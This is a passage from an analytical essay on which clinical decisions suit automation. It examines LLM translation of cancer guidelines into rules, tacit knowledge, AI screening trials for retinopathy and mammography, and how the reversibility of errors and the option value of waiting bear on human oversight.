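The model produced 40 rules for pancreatic cancer and 56 for lung cancer. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original text and agreed fairly well with each other (a kappa of 0.716 for both guidelines, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). For lung cancer, they judged on average 54.8% of the three-step method's translations completely correct, compared with 58.2% for a simpler method in which the model wrote the rules in one step. That difference could easily be due to chance. The three-step method left fewer recommendations untranslated.

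The pancreatic results were better, but they are a weaker test because the prompts already contained answers for some of the rules. All six worked examples in the prompts came from the pancreatic material, and one was the CT recommendation itself. The lung cancer figure is a better indication of how the model would perform on a new guideline.

The model rarely invented content. Its most common error was leaving something out, as when it dropped the word "urgent" or wrote that a patient needed surveillance without specifying what for. Gupta and colleagues classified such omissions as "incomplete translation but still clinically effective", which seems too lenient when the missing word determines how soon someone with suspected cancer gets a scan. The model also had trouble with sequence. One recommendation calls for a CT scan before doctors drain the bile duct, and the model consistently failed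 to represent the drainage as a separate procedure.

Some recommendations produced no rule. One, for example, is that every cancer alliance (a regional NHS partnership) should have a system for rapid access to a type of scan. This is clear enough as advice to an organisation, but it does not determine what should happen to a particular patient.

The CT recommendation shows why an accurate translation is not enough to make a decision encodable. The model's rule has the same logic as the one above, including the correct age limit, but its "weight loss" condition gives no amount because the original gives none. A reviewer comparing the two texts could fairly call the rule correct, although it fails the test of decidability. People also make translation mistakes. The researchers' own worked example applies the same rule to patients over 60, which leaves out anyone who is exactly 60.

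Gupta and colleagues then tested the pancreatic rules on 20 written descriptions of patients. On average per patient, 89.4% of the system's recommendations were right (precision), and it produced 76.6% of the recommendations it should have (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 82.5%.

The results for individual patients are less encouraging than that score. The system got every recommendation right for six of the 20 patients and missed at least one for 12. It missed one recommendation for all seven patients to whom it applied. The researchers attribute most errors to facts that the model omitted or added when it read the patient descriptions, not to the rules. They conclude that the system is not ready for clinical use and that experts will still have to review the rules.

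### Fixed rules compared with model reasoning

Language models can also read a guideline and decide what it implies for a patient, which would make coded rules unnecessary. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with coded rules. In the paper's system, MedDEx, a language model extracts the patient's details into a fixed form, ordinary code applies the guideline, and the model writes up the resulting plan.

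The most direct comparison used lung cancer cases. The model and the code each chose which of nine treatment scenarios in the guidelines applied to each patient, using the same patient details and the correct cancer stage. When the model also had the guideline's conditions for each scenario word for word, it matched the reference in 59.5% of cases, compared with 79.9% for the code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not help (58.3%), and adding worked examples lowered its agreement with the reference to 35.4%.

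The gap was mainly in choosing the exact scenario. When Lu and colleagues counted only whether the choice fell in the right group of scenarios, step-by-step reasoning and the code both scored 94.2%. The code's advantage in exact choices came almost entirely from patients whose cancer had spread. On another benchmark, of multiple-choice questions, MedDEx beat the best alternative by less than half a percentage point, because applying the guideline could leave several answers possible.

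The code's 79.9% measures its agreement with clinicians' treatment plans, which a program sorted into scenarios by keyword, rather than how often it followed the guideline. In some of the disagreements, the clinician may have had a good reason to depart from the guideline, or the keyword search may have misclassified the plan.

Every model in these tests was small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues used two much stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write the code for the rules, but did not test how well those models could apply a guideline themselves. With stronger models, the gap might be much smaller or disappear. Fixed rules would still have the advantage of always giving the same decision for the same inputs, by steps an auditor can follow.

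The results on cancer staging matter more for encodability. Doctors describe the stage of a lung cancer by the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and any spread to other organs (M). The definitions are explicit, so in MedDEx the model only had to find the evidence in the record, and code worked out the stage. This method beat every other in the study, but it got all three parts right in only 18.2% to 31.9% of cases, depending on the model and the record's language (Chinese or English). The code could not make up for evidence the models missed or misread, though larger models would probably read the records better.

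A further experiment kept the rules for choosing a scenario fixed and made their inputs progressively worse. With the full system, the rules matched the reference scenario in 67.0% of cases. When the inputs were a free-text description of the patient and a stage that the model had guessed, the figure fell to 24.7%. Checking only the rules would not have shown a hospital any problem in either case.

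Some wrong inputs do not change the decision. When Lu and colleagues removed the code that calculated the stage, exact staging fell from 26.9% to 8.1%, but agreement on the final treatment plan fell by only 1.3 percentage points, presumably because many of the staging errors did not move the patient into a different treatment scenario. In the CT rule, recording a patient's age as 72 instead of 71 changes nothing, but recording 59 instead of 60 cancels the prompt. Input checks should therefore concentrate on values close to a threshold.

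### Where the inputs come from

Decidability and executability therefore need a companion question: for each condition in the rule, where will the software get the answer?

The record already contains some answers, such as the patient's age, or weight loss if the practice has weighed the patient twice in the relevant period. Someone has to ask the patient for the others. For example, a patient may have had back pain for a month without mentioning it, or may have mentioned it to a doctor who did not write it down.

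A program needs a way to handle missing answers. The logic language that Gupta and colleagues used treats any fact that is not in the program as false, so under the CT rule, a patient with no recorded weights counts as not having lost weight and gets no prompt. Missing data has the opposite effect when a rule requires something to be absent. A program that cleared stroke patients for thrombolysis whenever it found no contraindication would clear a patient whose bleeding disorder nobody had entered. Designers can avoid this by giving each condition three possible values (yes, no and unknown) and escalating the case to a person when an unknown value could change the decision.

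Other answers require judgement even when the record is complete. NICE's draft defines a symptom as "unexplained" if the professional has not reached a diagnosis after taking a history, examining the patient and doing any tests available in primary care. Software cannot infer this from an empty diagnosis field, because the field is also empty if nobody has assessed the patient. A symptom is "persistent" if it lasts longer than a minor illness normally would, and the professional judges how long that is in each case. A lump "raises the suspicion of" cancer if its look or feel makes the professional believe that cancer is a significant possibility. A programmer can put each of these definitions into a rule, but the rule will contain a condition that only a clinician can judge.

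Before building anything, a hospital can test whether clinicians interpret a rule's inputs the same way. It can give two clinicians the same 50 records, ask them to fill in every input separately, and compare the answers. If they agree on age and weight but often disagree on whether weight loss is unexplained, the last input is the problem. The hospital can then look for a more precise definition, or let the software apply the rule while a clinician supplies that input.

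The second arrangement is a reasonable design, but it does not fully automate the decision. If "unexplained" determines who gets a scan, the clinician who fills it in still makes the most important judgement, even if the software places the order. Clinicians may also agree on which cases are "unexplained" without being able to say how they decided, in which case the written rule depends on tacit knowledge.

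## When expertise cannot be put into words

Under the encodability criterion, a decision is less suitable for automation if it relies on tacit knowledge, such as clinicians' unspoken sense of which weight loss is "unexplained". But a program that learns from examples needs only the clinicians' answers, so they don't have to explain their reasons. Such programs now read eye photographs and mammograms, so it is possible to check how much tacit knowledge hinders automation.

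### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the observation that people know more than they can tell. Most people can find a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to find it. Polanyi thought that even written rules depend on this kind of knowledge, since a person has to recognise when a rule applies.

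*Recognizing Tacit Knowledge in Medical Epistemology* (Henry, 2006) follows Polanyi in arguing that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge gained from experience. Henry uses this argument to criticise evidence-based medicine, which in his view treats only explicit, quantitative knowledge as real. He also worries that managers will use it to override good clinical practice.

Safavi-Naini and colleagues cite this article in support of the encodability criterion, but it supports the criterion poorly. If all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, every guideline does too. A pharmacist using a dosing table, for example, still has to notice when the weight on the chart can't be right. The criterion is useful only if it separates the tacit knowledge that software can acquire or do without from the tacit knowledge that it can't.

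The sociologist Harry Collins tried to make a similar distinction in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). In *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*, Henry explains Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge with the example of a patient who sees a doctor about a rash.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because of how people happen to interact. For example, a doctor running late does not notice that his patient is annoyed, though he could have noticed or she could have told him.

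People can't put somatic tacit knowledge into words because of the limits of the human body. Suppose the rash depends on small changes in skin temperature and antibody levels. The patient can't feel these changes, so she can't say exactly when the rash began, but a machine that measured them continuously could pinpoint the time.

Collective tacit knowledge depends on social and cultural judgements that change with the context. A written procedure for diagnosing rashes can help only if the patient finds the rash troublesome enough to see a doctor, and that threshold varies between cultures. The doctor must also be able to tell a rash from a bruise or a burn to pick the right procedure.

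Collins thinks people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but can never make all collective knowledge explicit, however much computing power they have. He counts as explicit anything that can be transmitted as a digital pattern without loss, including readings from a machine. The encodability criterion is narrower and concerns what people can state in a guideline or protocol.

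Henry applies the argument to machines. He doubts that a machine could reliably identify a rash that kept changing shape, colour and place on the body, or that appeared on sunburned skin, without a person to say when the rash was there. DERM, the skin cancer program, is only a partial counterexample. It recognises widely varying lesions, but only after a GP has decided the mole is worrying and someone has pointed a camera at it, so people still supply much of what Collins would call collective knowledge.

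A hospital can't sort its decisions into Collins's three kinds by asking its staff, because, as Collins notes, the doctor looking at the rash experiences all three in the same way. Henry and his colleagues instead filmed routine consultations and then interviewed the doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, things people had failed to notice at the time. This suggests that a good deal of what passes for intuition could be written down. But interviews can only bring out what people can put into words, so the study was bound to miss the knowledge most important to the argument, which is the kind people can't express.

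### Two conflicting claims about intuition

Safavi-Naini and colleagues argue that pattern recognition suits automation where training data exist. They also argue that tasks dependent on tacit clinical intuition may remain unsuitable "regardless of performance metrics", because such knowledge "resists encoding entirely". Both claims apply to a radiologist's first impression of a scan, because it is both pattern recognition and intuition.

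The paper does not limit its claim about pattern recognition to common diseases with stable patterns, or its claim about intuition to hunches about a particular patient. That distinction would be sensible, but it would not justify ignoring performance. If software does as well as good clinicians on a fair test of a task, it has acquired whatever the task requires, whether or not anyone can state it. A performance figure may deserve distrust because of faults in the test, for instance if it left out difficult cases or measured the wrong outcome, but such faults can occur just as easily when the knowledge is explicit.

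The reference for the claim about intuition does not support it. In *An analysis of clinical reasoning through a recent and comprehensive approach*, Pelaccia, Tardif and colleagues (2011) explain dual-process theory to medical teachers. They call the intuitive system "tacit", but they do not discuss machines or whether anyone could encode the knowledge that intuition relies on.

Some of what they write suggests otherwise. They describe intuition as the recognition of typical patterns of signs, which clinicians develop by seeing many varied cases and getting feedback on them. This is fairly close to how developers train an image classifier. They also advise teachers to ask students "What makes you say that?" to make them aware of the cues behind a quick diagnosis. This advice would make little sense if intuition could not be put into words at all.

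Pelaccia and colleagues also explain when to trust intuition, borrowing a distinction between "kind" environments, where feedback is immediate and clear, and "wicked" ones, where it is late, inconsistent or missing. Clinical work is mostly wicked, because doctors often never learn what happened to a patient, and a patient may recover or get worse for reasons unrelated to the doctor's decision. This may be why experienced doctors sometimes perform worse than less experienced ones.

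Missing feedback is as bad for software as it is for doctors. If a hospital never finds out which of its diagnoses were wrong, its doctors can't learn from experience, and it has no reliable answers to train a program on.

### Programs that learn from examples

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known argument that computers can't have this kind of skill. Thornton (2010), in *Clinical judgement, expertise and skilled coping*, explains it with the example of picking out a red square from a set of coloured shapes. A programmer might write a rule to count the sides, but the computer then needs a rule for finding a side, and another for finding the points on that side. Each rule needs further rules to apply it. If the programmer says that at some point the computer can apply a rule without a further rule, Dreyfus asks why skill should need rules at all.

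This is a serious problem for a program in which people write every rule. It is much less serious for a program that learns from examples, because nobody has to write the rule for finding a side. The developer supplies pictures with the correct answers, and training adjusts the program until its answers match them.

Reading scans is a good test of whether tacit skill rules out automation, because much of the skill is too fast to describe. The review *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* reports that radiologists can detect abnormalities with about 70% accuracy after seeing an image for 200 milliseconds. If tacit skill did rule out automation, software should fail at this task.

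The first large test of full automation was for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the program IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at primary care clinics in the United States. Clinic staff photographed each person's eyes, and the program decided whether the person had more than mild retinopathy. A specialist reading centre determined the correct answers from more detailed images.

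The program's sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%, both above the targets set in advance. It missed about 25 of the 198 people who had the disease. It could give a result for 96% of participants. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, and its maker now sells it as LumineticsCore. The FDA later cleared two other programs, EyeArt and AEYE-DS, for similar use.

The diagnosis is fully automated, so no clinician looks at the photograph before the patient is either referred to an eye specialist or advised to come back in a year. A later randomised trial showed why clinics might want this. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) offered young people with diabetes either an immediate AI eye exam or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Uptake of AI retinopathy exams was slow at first, with only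 about 15,000 claims in a large US insurance database up to mid-2023.

Retinopathy is only partly a case of tacit knowledge, however. Doctors had long graded the disease on a written scale, and the developers built the program partly from separate detectors for known signs such as small haemorrhages. The tacit part was seeing those signs in a photograph, and the program learned to do that well enough for screening.

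The largest randomised evidence comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported screening (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The software scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

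The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 82 and 93 cancers according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial established that AI was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance, since the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance, so Lund University's account overstates the result by presenting it as fewer missed cancers.

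Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain came from finding 29% more cancers at screening, and the rest from having fewer interval cancers. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

The MASAI trial tested AI as an aid to radiologists, although it is often cited as proof that AI can read mammograms by itself. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the software only determined how many radiologists read each one. The trial is strong evidence that a program can learn to judge risk from images, but weaker evidence that a screening service could work without a radiologist reading the mammograms.

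A Spanish trial by Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) came closer to that. It tested a strategy in which software declared low-risk mammograms normal without a human reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. All 31,301 women also had standard double reading, so radiologists still looked at every mammogram. The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading, and reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. It also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, too many to meet the trial's standard for being no worse than usual care.

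This approach automates the reading of low-risk mammograms and augments radiologists' reading of the others. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that radiologists would have left about two-thirds of the exams unread. Because the trial ran both strategies on the same women, it could identify the cancers that radiologists found among the mammograms the software cleared, but it could not measure how a service performs once nobody reads those mammograms.

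### Clinical and statistical prediction

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared how well clinicians and simple statistical methods predicted outcomes such as who would respond to treatment or commit another crime. In nearly all of them, the statistical methods did at least as well as the clinicians.

In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) repeated the comparison with 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were on average about 10% more accurate than clinicians. They were clearly better in 63 studies, about equal in 65 and clearly worse in eight. The clinicians' experience made little difference. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which suggests that meeting the patient does not always improve a prediction.

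Meehl himself supplied the most famous objection to relying on formulas. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a certain professor goes to the cinema on most Friday evenings. An observer who learns that the professor broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula. Clinicians also meet patients with some rare but decisive feature that no formula includes.

The broken-leg objection is sound, but it helps clinicians only if they can tell a real exception from ordinary variation. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions and would often do better to follow it every time.

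The second reads of DERM's discharges show how many overrides it can take to find one more cancer. In the earlier example of 1,000 lesions, 60 of them cancers, a second read is expected to raise sensitivity from 95% to 98%, which would mean finding about two more cancers. To do this, readers who overturn 40% to 50% of about 400 proposed discharges would keep 160 to 200 patients in the urgent queue, so roughly one override in 100 would catch a cancer. A trust might well think this worthwhile, but such a low rate does not suggest that the readers are good at spotting exceptions.

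An older study suggests letting experts assess the cues and a formula combine them. For *Expert measurement and mechanical combination* (1972), the psychologist Hillel Einhorn had pathologists examine biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated several features of each biopsy and then judged the overall severity. The overall judgements did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical combination of the same pathologists' ratings did. The pathologists could see what mattered, which is a tacit skill, but they were poor at weighing it up. Needing people to perceive cues is therefore not in itself a reason to let them make the final decision.

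### Language models in diagnosis and management

Formulas and image classifiers each do one narrow task. Language models can deal with a patient's whole story, so they are a harder test of the claim that clinical reasoning can't be automated. Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 physicians at a Belgian university hospital for *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*. Some said that clinical reasoning can't be automated but gave no clear reason. Others said that medical reasoning can't be reduced to a set of rules because every consultation is unique. That is at best an objection to rule-based software, and language models don't work from medical rules that someone wrote for them.

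*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's system AMIE with 20 primary care physicians. Actors played patients in 159 scenarios and chatted by text, without knowing whether a doctor or the software was replying. AMIE diagnosed more accurately, and specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures. But the format favoured the software, because the doctors were not used to typed consultations and could not see or examine anyone.

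Deciding what to do next for a patient, or management, looks less like pattern recognition. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 92 physicians to use either GPT-4 and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. On five written cases, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher. GPT-4 alone scored about the same as the doctors who used it, and much stronger models have appeared since. The rule that deliberate, System II tasks require augmentation implies that the doctors should have added something to GPT-4's performance, but the scores did not show that they did. However, experts wrote the scoring guide, so the scores measured agreement with those experts on written cases, not benefit to patients.

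*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) followed 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed the visits judged that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than the others, but their patients did not report significantly better outcomes. Many of the patients probably had illnesses that would have passed anyway, so the study may have been unable to detect a benefit to them.

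The most useful result for the argument about tacit knowledge comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). In this randomised study, 1,298 members of the public read descriptions of medical situations and tried to work out what might be wrong and where to seek care. When given the full descriptions directly, language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who chatted with the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used other sources such as a search engine.

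The models had the medical knowledge in both situations. In the chats, people often left out important details or did not use a correct suggestion. A good doctor knows which detail to ask about and can tell when a patient has not understood. Newer models may be better at this, but developers have to test this skill with people, because a score on complete case descriptions does not measure it.

### What a clinician at the bedside may add

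Laghi, Shaikh and Caccani (2024), in *Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles*, make a strong case for tacit judgement in deciding when to put a breathing tube into a patient who has too little oxygen in the blood but is not struggling to breathe. Waiting risks harm from lack of oxygen, but the tube and the ventilator carry dangers of their own. Laghi and colleagues argue that none of the many blood oxygen cut-offs researchers have proposed, from 92% down to 80%, is reliable.

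The paper's example is a man of 73 with COVID-19, whose oxygen reading was often in the 80s and sometimes in the 70s. He met many of the cut-offs for a breathing tube. But he was alert, watched television and chatted with his family by phone, so his doctors held off, and he eventually went home. The paper argues that an experienced physician at the bedside senses far more than words can express, and would judge the same patient quite differently if relying on a junior doctor's account over the telephone. It calls the search for an algorithm with a number at each step futile.

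Part of this argument is weaker than it seems. A model could combine many measurements, even though no single oxygen reading is enough. Laghi and colleagues also state quite clearly that they mainly look for whether the patient's thinking has become impaired, which a nurse could check and record every hour.

Software that reads only the chart still misses cues that nobody has written down, such as the fact that the man is following a television programme. Even a recorded cue may be wrong. Fingertip oxygen readings can differ from the true value by four percentage points or more, and they are less accurate in people with darker skin. A doctor who sees that a patient looks much worse than the reading suggests can order a blood test.

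A second difficulty is that nobody knows the correct answer, because nobody can observe what would have happened to this man if he had been intubated. A model trained on past cases would learn which patients doctors chose to intubate, including any bad habits in those choices. Comparing death rates between patients who were and weren't intubated does not solve this, because doctors tend to intubate the patients who worry them most. Physicians can't learn from outcomes they never see either, so their confidence in their own intuition also needs evidence.

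Thornton describes interviews with anaesthetists, one of whom had been a consultant for 15 years and still felt "like a fish out of water" in an unfamiliar operating theatre. Radiology software also tends to be less accurate in new hospitals. But the anaesthetist knew he was out of place and could slow down or ask for help, while a program will usually produce answers as before unless its developers have built in a check for unfamiliar data.

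Finally, some decisions depend on what people value. Dowie and Kaltoft (2018), in *The Future of Health Is Self-Production and Co-Creation*, point out that knowledge alone can't settle a decision, because someone also has to judge which outcomes are preferable. In the Spanish trial, among women who had standard digital mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 and recalled about 13 more women per 1,000. More data would make these figures more precise, but would not show whether finding one more cancer is worth recalling about eight more women.

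A screening programme can settle such a question once by choosing a threshold for everyone, which software can then apply. This is harder for the decision about the breathing tube, because one patient may accept any treatment that offers a chance of survival and another may dread the ventilator more than death. The software would need the individual patient's wishes as an input, and the patient may not have formed them until someone explained the choice.

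### A revised test

Software has learned tasks that experts can't fully describe, so the evidence does not support treating tacit knowledge as a barrier in itself. Problems arise when the right answers are unknown or the software doesn't receive important information. A team considering automation would therefore do better to ask three more specific questions.

The first is whether trustworthy outcome labels exist, meaning correct answers that do not simply repeat what clinicians decided. The retinopathy trial used a reading centre that had better images than the program, and MASAI waited up to two years for interval cancers to appear. The labels must also cover the patients the software would clear. If a trust sends people home after a benign result and never follows them up, it has labels only for everyone else. Where a good outcome depends on the patient's values, a medical label covers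 only part of the decision.

Next, the team should ask whether the software receives the relevant cues. It can test this by having one group of clinicians judge patients from the recorded data alone while another group sees the same patients in person. If the clinicians who see the patients predict outcomes better, the record is missing something important. If they are more confident but no more accurate, the record may not be missing anything important.

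The third question is whether the service would detect errors after introducing the software. Good results in a trial may not last, because the patients, the cameras or the software can change. Someone has to find out what happened to the patients whom no clinician reviewed, for example by checking cancer records or having clinicians read a random sample of their images.

The answers differ widely between the decisions discussed so far:

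| Decision | Trustworthy labels? | Relevant cues recorded? | Errors detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for diabetic retinopathy | Yes, from more detailed images | Yes, if the photograph is usable | Usually at the next yearly exam, if the patient attends |
| Clearing a low-risk mammogram | Yes, from biopsies and interval cancers | Mostly | Yes, but some only after two years |
| Discharging a patient after a benign DERM result | Only if the trust follows up discharged patients | Only what the photographs show | Only if the patient returns or the trust checks cancer records |
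| Intubating an alert patient with low oxygen | No, because nobody sees the result of the other choice | Partly | Rarely, because a bad outcome could follow either choice |

How to respond to a "no" depends on the column. If cues are missing, staff may be able to record them, as a nurse could with the patient's alertness. If errors go unnoticed, the service can pay for follow-up. Missing labels are the hardest to fix. Without them, neither the developers nor the hospital can tell whether the software is better than the doctors, so a clinician should keep making the decision, even though the clinician's judgement is equally untested.

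Written rules still have an advantage under this test, because an auditor can find some errors by reading them, before any patient is harmed. To find errors in a learned program, the service usually has to wait for outcomes. An interval cancer found 18 months after a normal mammogram counts as a detected error, but the cancer may have spread by then.

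## Judging whether a wrong decision can be undone

Finding an error helps a patient only if someone can still correct it. The reversibility criterion is meant to capture this, but Safavi-Naini and colleagues word it as "irreversible or high-stakes decisions", which mixes reversibility with stakes. Reversibility itself has several parts, so the criterion covers at least four properties that can vary separately.

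### Four properties in one phrase

The severity of a wrong decision is separate from whether it can be undone. Suppose a surgeon removes one patient's gallbladder and another's kidney because of suspicious growths, and a pathologist reports a week later that both growths were harmless. Neither organ can be restored, the surgeon learned of both errors equally late, and both operations could have waited. But removing the kidney was the more severe error, because people live well without a gallbladder, while the second patient now depends on a single kidney.

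Another property is whether anyone can undo the harm. Suppose two patients receive too much of a drug that prevents blood clots, one heparin and the other fondaparinux, and a nurse notices both mistakes within the hour. A doctor can neutralise the heparin with protamine. Protamine has no effect on fondaparinux, so the second patient has to wait for the drug to wear off and may bleed in the meantime.

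Errors also differ in how soon someone notices them. People with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, but prescribers occasionally write "daily" by mistake. If a pharmacist spots this on the second day, the patient will probably come to no harm. If nobody notices until the patient has mouth ulcers and an infection, the bone marrow may have stopped making enough blood cells, which can be fatal even though the antidote is the same.

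Finally, decisions differ in how long they can wait. A surgeon who finds an intact aortic aneurysm (a bulge in the body's main artery) on a scan usually has weeks to plan the operation and ask for a second opinion. If the aneurysm has burst, the patient may die within the hour. A wrong decision about surgery can kill the patient in either case, but the surgeon has time to check it only if the aneurysm is intact.

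Severity matters however quickly people notice an error. For the rest, an error is reversible if

```
time to notice + time to correct  <  time until the harm is permanent
```

How quickly an error is caught depends on the service as well as the software. A hospital ward where a pharmacist reviews prescriptions every day will usually catch a methotrexate error in time, but a care home that reviews them once a month may not. A developer therefore can't declare a decision reversible for every customer.

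### From errors to lasting harm

Suppose software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 1% of them, or 100, wrong. If staff notice and undo 90% of the errors in time, 10 patients suffer lasting harm, compared with 100 if none of the errors can be undone.

```
lasting harms = decisions × error rate × share not undone in time

10,000 × 1% × 10%  = 10
10,000 × 1% × 100% = 100
```

To get from 100 to 10 through accuracy alone, the developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. Paying for better follow-up may be easier.

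Undoing 90% of errors is hard because someone has to notice each error, notice it early enough, and then correct it. If each of these steps works 90% of the time, staff undo only about 73 of every 100 errors, and 27 patients suffer lasting harm instead of 10.

With the sensitivity and specificity used earlier, about 45 of every 10,000 patients DERM discharged would have cancer. All 45 might return within weeks and do well, or many might return only after a melanoma had spread. The company's figure of 99.5% correct discharges is consistent with either outcome, so a trust would have to measure how long these patients take to return and how advanced their cancers are by then.

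The calculation applies to people too. If clinicians made the same 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 2%, and nobody could undo the errors, 200 patients would suffer lasting harm. An error does more harm when it can't be undone, so there is more reason to give the decision to whoever makes fewer errors, which may be the software. More human oversight helps only if it prevents errors or reveals them sooner, and that depends on how many errors a reviewer catches.

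Speed is a better reason to be more careful with software. If a program makes 10,000 decisions a month and its errors take six months to come to light, it will have made 60,000 decisions before anyone notices a problem. At a 1% error rate, 600 of those will be wrong. One clinician would need years to make that many errors, and colleagues would not all repeat the same mistake. When errors are slow to appear, a health service can limit the damage by starting with few patients, even if no one reviews each decision.

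### When doing nothing cannot be undone

Asking a clinician to confirm an irreversible intervention, as in the heart-monitoring example, protects patients from wrong actions but not from a wrong decision to do nothing, which can be just as hard to undo.

Pope, Aufderheide and colleagues (2000), in *Missed Diagnoses of Acute Cardiac Ischemia in the Emergency Department*, studied 10,689 patients who came to US emergency departments with chest pain or similar symptoms. Doctors mistakenly sent home 19 of the 889 who were having a heart attack. After adjustment for other risks, those sent home were about 1.9 times as likely to die as those admitted. The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few cases (confidence interval 0.7 to 5.2).

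An unnecessary admission costs money and disrupts a night's sleep, but a doctor can end it the next morning. A wrong discharge takes the patient away from the monitors and staff that would have revealed the mistake. The hospital may never hear about it, especially if the patient dies elsewhere, whereas a surgeon who removes a healthy organ will learn of the error from the pathologist's report.

A missed cancer is similar. If software labels a melanoma benign, the patient is no worse off at first. The harm comes as the tumour grows while everyone believes it needs no treatment.

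Some decisions have no safe default. If a doctor wrongly gives a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug, the patient may bleed into the brain, but if the doctor wrongly withholds it, the patient loses brain tissue that the drug might have saved. Both errors are irreversible, so reversibility can't be the basis for choosing between them. A team assessing such a decision should work out what happens to the patient if each possible output, including "no action", is wrong, and what happens while the software waits for confirmation.

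### When waiting is worth its cost

Economists have a way to work out when to delay an irreversible decision. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced what is now usually called option value or quasi-option value. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic model, in which someone must choose whether to develop a piece of land now or wait until a second period. The development can't be reversed, and its future benefits are uncertain now but will be known by the second period.

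If the owner develops now, the second period offers no choice. If the owner waits, the choice comes after the uncertainty has gone. In terms of a treatment that a doctor can give now or later, the comparison is:

```
choose after learning more:   E[ max(treat, do not treat) ]
choose on present knowledge:  max( E[treat], E[do not treat] )

option value = the first line minus the second
```

Here E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. The first line can't be smaller than the second, because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made without the new information. So the option value is never negative, even for a person who doesn't mind risk.

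For example, suppose a man has a small prostate tumour with a 30% chance of being dangerous. If the tumour is dangerous, an operation gives him 10 units of benefit. If it is harmless, the operation does him 4 units of harm, because it may leave him incontinent or impotent with no benefit. Not operating counts as zero.

Operating now has an expected value of 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2, so on present knowledge the operation is barely worth having. But suppose a test in a year will show which kind of tumour he has. If he waits for the result, he will have the operation only if the tumour is dangerous, so the expected value rises to 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the option value of waiting is 2.8.

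This assumes that waiting does no harm. In Fisher's model, undeveloped land can still be developed later, but a tumour may grow while the patient waits. If a year's delay reduces the benefit of the operation from 10 to 8, waiting is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, which is still much better than 0.2. If the tumour's growth would reduce the benefit to below about 0.7, he should have the operation now.

Doctors already use watchful waiting, in which they monitor a patient with regular tests and hold off on treatment. *A Real Options Approach to Watchful Waiting* (Driffield and Smith, 2007) analyses this as a way of preserving the option to start treatment.

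Fisher stresses that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something. If no test is coming, the man with the tumour gains nothing by waiting a year. Information is valuable only if he can still act on it. The argument for waiting also fails if treatment is easy to reverse, because a doctor can start it and stop it if it turns out to be wrong.

Handing a case from software to a clinician delays the decision. As with any delay, this is worthwhile if the clinician might learn something that changes the decision, and if that possible benefit outweighs the harm of waiting. Looking again at the same photograph of an uncertain mole may add little, but a new photograph after three months would show whether the mole has changed. Most repeat prescriptions, which a pilot in Utah has begun to renew automatically, can wait a day for a doctor, but ventricular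 fibrillation needs immediate treatment because the heart quivers and pumps no blood.

### How regulators use reversibility

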